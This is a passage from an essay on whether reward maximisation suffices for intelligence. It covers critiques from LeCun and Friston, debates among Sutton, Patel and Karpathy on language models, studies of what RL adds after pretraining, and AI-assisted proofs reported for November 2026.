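Silver and colleagues reply that an RL agent can construct and use internal state, which behaviourism did not allow. This answers the charge of behaviourism as far as the agent-environment loop is concerned. Sutton's common model of an agent also includes a value function and a model of the world, both of which a strict behaviourist would have left out.

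Chomsky also complained, more specifically, that outside the laboratory Skinner called anything a reinforcement if it seemed to explain what a person did. That complaint still applies. Any behaviour is optimal under some reward, so a biologist who sees a squirrel bury nuts and infers that it is rewarded for burying nuts has explained nothing. The explanation has content only if the biologist names the reward beforehand, such as relief from hunger, and shows that burying nuts serves it.

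### Whether most knowledge comes from prediction

In a 2016 lecture, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was learning to predict the world without labels, supervised learning was the icing, and RL was the cherry. He based the comparison on how much information each kind of feedback provides.

DeepMind's Atari program received much more data from each screen than from each reward. It shrank each screen to 84 × 84 pixels in 256 shades of grey, which takes 7,056 × 8 = 56,448 bits to store. Its reward was −1, 0 or 1, which carries at most 1.6 bits. Neighbouring pixels are mostly alike, so a screen holds less than 56,448 bits of information, but a learner that predicts the next screen still has far more to learn from than one that uses only the reward.

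In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel suggested that reward was too small a thing to learn everything from. Sutton didn't dispute this, but answered that the agent learns from all its data. In his design, the model of the world learns from everything the agent senses, and reward is a small but crucial part of that. Silver and colleagues make the complementary point that predictions alone give an agent no reason to choose one action over another.

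The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks agents should learn from reward alone, but few RL researchers think that. LeCun's own 2022 design for an autonomous machine contains a world model, an actor, a built-in cost and a critic that learns to predict future cost. If cost is treated as negative reward, this design is very close to Sutton's model. The remaining disagreement is about which part researchers should work on.

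### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston questions whether agents need reward. In his theory, active inference, an agent has expectations about what it will observe, and it acts to make them come true. For example, a person who expects to be warm moves to the fire. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston and two colleagues used this idea to get an underpowered car up a hill, a standard RL problem, without using any reward.

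To choose between plans, the agent compares what it predicts under each plan with what it prefers to observe. When its observations leave no doubt about its situation, it picks the plan with the lowest risk:

risk = Σ over outcomes: predicted probability × ln(predicted probability / preferred probability)

One could reply that preferences are just rewards under another name. Suppose the agent prefers to be warm with a probability of 90% and cold with a probability of 10%. We can try to turn these preferences into rewards by setting the reward for each outcome to the logarithm of its preferred probability, which gives −0.105 for warm and −2.303 for cold.

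| Plan | Chance of being warm | Risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay by the fire | 100% | 0.105 | −0.105 |
| Go outside | 50% | 0.511 | −1.204 |
| Stay with a probability of 80%, otherwise go out | 90% | 0 | −0.325 |

A reward maximiser stays by the fire, while the active-inference agent tosses a weighted coin because that plan exactly matches its preferences. No choice of rewards can reproduce this preference for the coin toss, since the expected reward of a mixture always lies between those of its parts. The two theories therefore differ, and active inference violates the independence axiom.

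In practice the difference can be tiny. If the agent prefers to be warm 99.99% of the time, the risk of staying by the fire falls to 0.0001. Silver and colleagues object that minimising surprise cannot direct an agent towards many different goals. This is their weakest reply, because a designer can set the preferred observations to anything, including checkmate. Friston's agent still exchanges actions and observations with an environment, so if he is right, that exchange remains central even though reward does not.

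### Innate structure, imitation and culture

Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge must be innate, because an agent may need it before it has had time to learn it from its own experience. Their example is a newborn gazelle that may have to run from a lion. They attribute such knowledge to evolution, and suggest that reproductive success is itself one possible reward.

This reply defends the claim about reward but weakens the claim about method. If evolution counts as maximising reward, then reward did produce the gazelle's legs and its fear of lions. But Sutton and Barto's textbook doesn't count evolution as an RL method. An animal that starts with the results of half a billion years of selection is poor evidence that learning within one life is the best route to intelligence. Abel and colleagues list starting agents from a blank slate among the field's unexamined assumptions.

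Sutton's most unusual position is on imitation. He told Patel that psychologists know of basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error but none for imitation, and that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature. Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic. Making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely take so many steps that nobody could work them out alone, so the young have to copy their elders.

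Sutton agreed with Henrich, but called culture a small thing on top of trial and error. He made a better argument, about muscles, in the Sequoia Capital podcast, where he pointed out that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but not how to move the tongue. Javed added that if he copied Sutton's mouth movements exactly, he would make a different sound. The pupil has a target sound and has to find the movements by trial and error.

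That is true of the movements, but it doesn't answer Henrich's point, because the pupil learned what to aim for from somebody else. Silver and colleagues can describe this within the loop of agent and environment by treating other people as a part of the environment worth watching, but that doesn't show that trial and error produced most of what the pupil learned. Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding people. The relevant comparison is a person raised without any culture, who would probably catch few seals.

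### Sutton, Patel and Karpathy on language models

These objections now matter in practice because of language models. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, they learn to predict the next token of human-written text. Most are then trained further, including with RL.

Silver and Sutton granted that training on human text had produced very general systems, but argued that this approach is limited because new theorems and technologies are by definition not in the data. They argued that a system trained to please human raters is also limited, because it cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton proposed using rewards based on measured results instead. For example, a person who eats a cake can report whether it was good, while a rater who only reads the recipe has to guess.

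Their main example was AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It then reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Patel accepted that future systems would learn mostly from experience, but asked why they couldn't start from a language model. Sutton answered, roughly, that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, so there must be some truth to check it against. In RL, the right action is the one that brings reward. A model that only predicts text has no goal, he argued, so none of its outputs is right or wrong, and its training gives it no prior knowledge. Patel replied that the model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton said this wasn't a goal, because predicting a token does not change what comes next.

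Sutton is right about pretraining alone. In his and Barto's 1981 terms, it is an open-loop problem, because the model's answer to one passage of text doesn't affect which passage comes next. But his argument doesn't show that pretraining is useless to a system that acquires a goal later. Once somebody rewards the model for correct answers to mathematics problems, there is a truth to check its answers against, and what it learned from textbooks is a good first guess. When Patel raised this, Sutton said that mathematics was different because it was closer to planning than to learning about the physical world.

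In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation is simply RL with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts one token. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for producing the token that a person wrote and 0 otherwise. The average RL update then has the same direction as the imitation update, as Patel's argument implies, but it is multiplied by the probability that the model already gives to that token. If that probability is one in a thousand, the imitation update is a thousand times as large per example, and this difference in size is the whole advantage of instructive feedback.

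Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, took a position between the two in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He agreed that animals don't learn by supervised learning and that language models contain human choices at every stage. But he doubted both of the usual proofs that learning from scratch can work. AlphaZero did it in Go, which he called a harder version of tic-tac-toe. Animals don't start from scratch, he argued, because evolution has already set most of their brains. A baby zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random.

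AI companies cannot rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on the internet instead. Karpathy therefore called pretraining "our crappy evolution", a way to avoid a cold start before RL. In his view, this produces a "ghost", an imperfect copy of humanity's documents, rather than an animal. Further training may make it more like an animal, or it may stay different, as planes did from birds.

The cold start matters because a learner that never succeeds has no reward to learn from. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, with ten options at each, one of them correct. A learner that picks at random finds the proof once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts on average, so in practice it never earns a reward. A learner that has read enough proofs to choose the right step 95% of the time succeeds in 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% of attempts, or about one in 170, which is often enough for RL to work.

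### Whether RL adds abilities or draws them out

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear demonstration of what RL can do after pretraining. Its researchers trained a pretrained model with RL alone, without worked examples of reasoning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school pupils, the model's success rate on a single try rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned by itself to write longer solutions and to go back over its mistakes. For the finished version, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added some worked examples before RL, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read.

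In his review of 2025, which hsu.cy (2025) reposted, Karpathy attributes most of that year's progress in capabilities to longer runs of this kind of training on models of about the same size.

Yang Yue and colleagues asked where the new ability came from, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Instead of counting only first tries, they gave models many tries at each problem and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. This can reverse a comparison, as two made-up problems show:

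| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem X in one try | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of solving problem Y in one try | 1% | 0% |
| Average over both, one try | 5.5% | 40% |
| Average over both, at least once in 256 tries | 96% | 50% |

RL has made this model much more reliable on X, but the model has lost Y altogether. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model and its RL-trained version many tries at each of the 30 AIME problems. The trained version solved 19, all of which the original also solved. The original solved four more, and neither solved the remaining seven. They concluded that RL had mostly made the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

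Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 that a correct answer doesn't prove the reasoning was sound. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models did better than the original model. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and found that the original model gave valid solutions to some hard problems, so guessing can't explain all of its correct answers.

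Other replies changed the training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA ran RL for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks the original failed on every attempt. But the original had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RL, so RL had already shaped it indirectly. Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner test with functions on strings of letters, invented so that no model could have seen them in earlier training. They first taught a model the individual functions, then trained it with RL on problems that combined two of them. This taught it to combine more than two, which supervised training on the same kind of problem did not.

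Whether an ability was "already there" before RL has no sharp answer. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited tries it would eventually write any proof. If RL raises the chance of a proof from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, it has in theory only drawn the proof out, but in practice nobody could have found it by sampling the model before. The early results show that short runs of RL on small models mostly sharpened existing skills. They don't establish a limit for longer runs, and Yuan and colleagues' experiment suggests how RL could pass any such limit, by combining skills into new ones.

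### The mathematics of November 2026

Mathematics offers the hardest test of whether systems that start from human text can go beyond it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's language model (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written for the proof checker Lean. On 21 November, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI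 released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

A model trained on human text can do more than repeat what people know, at least in mathematics, where it can produce proofs that nobody has written before.

These results don't contradict Silver and Sutton's more careful claim that imitating people "in isolation" would not be enough. Developers train such models with RL after pretraining, and a proof checker provides the kind of reward based on outcomes that Silver and Sutton recommended. But Sutton had also told Patel that language models were the wrong place to start, and here starting from one worked very well. To find out how much each stage contributed, someone would have to give the same problem to the same model without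 its RL training, and to a learner that had never read any mathematics.

Sutton treats mathematics as a special case because a program proving theorems does not have to learn what its "moves" do. As he said on the Sequoia Capital podcast, Lean determines exactly what follows from each step, as the rules do in Go. In his view, the real difficulty is learning a model of the world and then planning with it. He knew of no system that did so, though he expected that someone might find a counterexample. MuZero, which Silver and others at DeepMind built, is one, since it learned its own model of Atari games and planned with it. Javed narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that the system has discovered for itself.

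In the same conversation, Javed said that today's systems completely lack the ability to form new abstractions and plan with them to discover new knowledge. That claim is now hard to defend for mathematics, but it is more plausible for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. There, no checker can immediately verify whether a step was right, and, as Sutton stresses, a model with frozen weights cannot store what it learns.

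These systems change little about the description claim. The loop describes a prover well, with proof steps as actions, Lean's responses as observations and a finished proof as the reward. It can also describe pretraining, by treating the model as an agent whose actions never affect what it observes next, but this adds nothing to the usual account of supervised learning. Much of such a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so a science of agents that treats pretraining as a degenerate case will explain little about where that knowledge came from.

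The claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence remains untested, and nobody has yet produced an agent that learned a human language from reward alone. Language models acquired grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning from prediction, which shows that a system can get these abilities without maximising reward. This doesn't refute the claim, because reward could be enough without being necessary. But the claim has lost some of its appeal, because Silver and colleagues presented it in 2021 as a way to unify abilities that researchers had studied separately, and prediction has since unified many of them.

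The claim about method has a stronger and a milder version. The stronger version is that RL should do without human data, and the evidence so far is against it, since the strongest general systems all began with human text. The milder version is that learning from results takes systems further than imitation can, and the evidence since DeepSeek-R1 strongly supports it. Sutton seems closer to the milder version in 2026 than he was when he spoke with Patel. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that language models were an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. He regards them as an example of the bitter lesson because they use so much computation, but he also thinks the lesson will later count against them because the supply of human text is finite. Patel has also moved towards Sutton, and expects language models to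 reach human-level AI first and then build successors along the lines Sutton describes.

### Companies that start from experience

Two of the researchers who made these arguments are now trying to show that the stronger version is right. Sutton left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Silver had left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that also aims to build systems that learn from experience instead of human data.

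Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible today because the memory alone would use more than that. Sutton estimates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so the lab would need a version that runs on 2,000 watts now. Javed also expects the new methods to do worse than existing ones before they do better, which he thinks is why large companies will not try them. If he is right, poor results in the first few years would be weak evidence against the idea.
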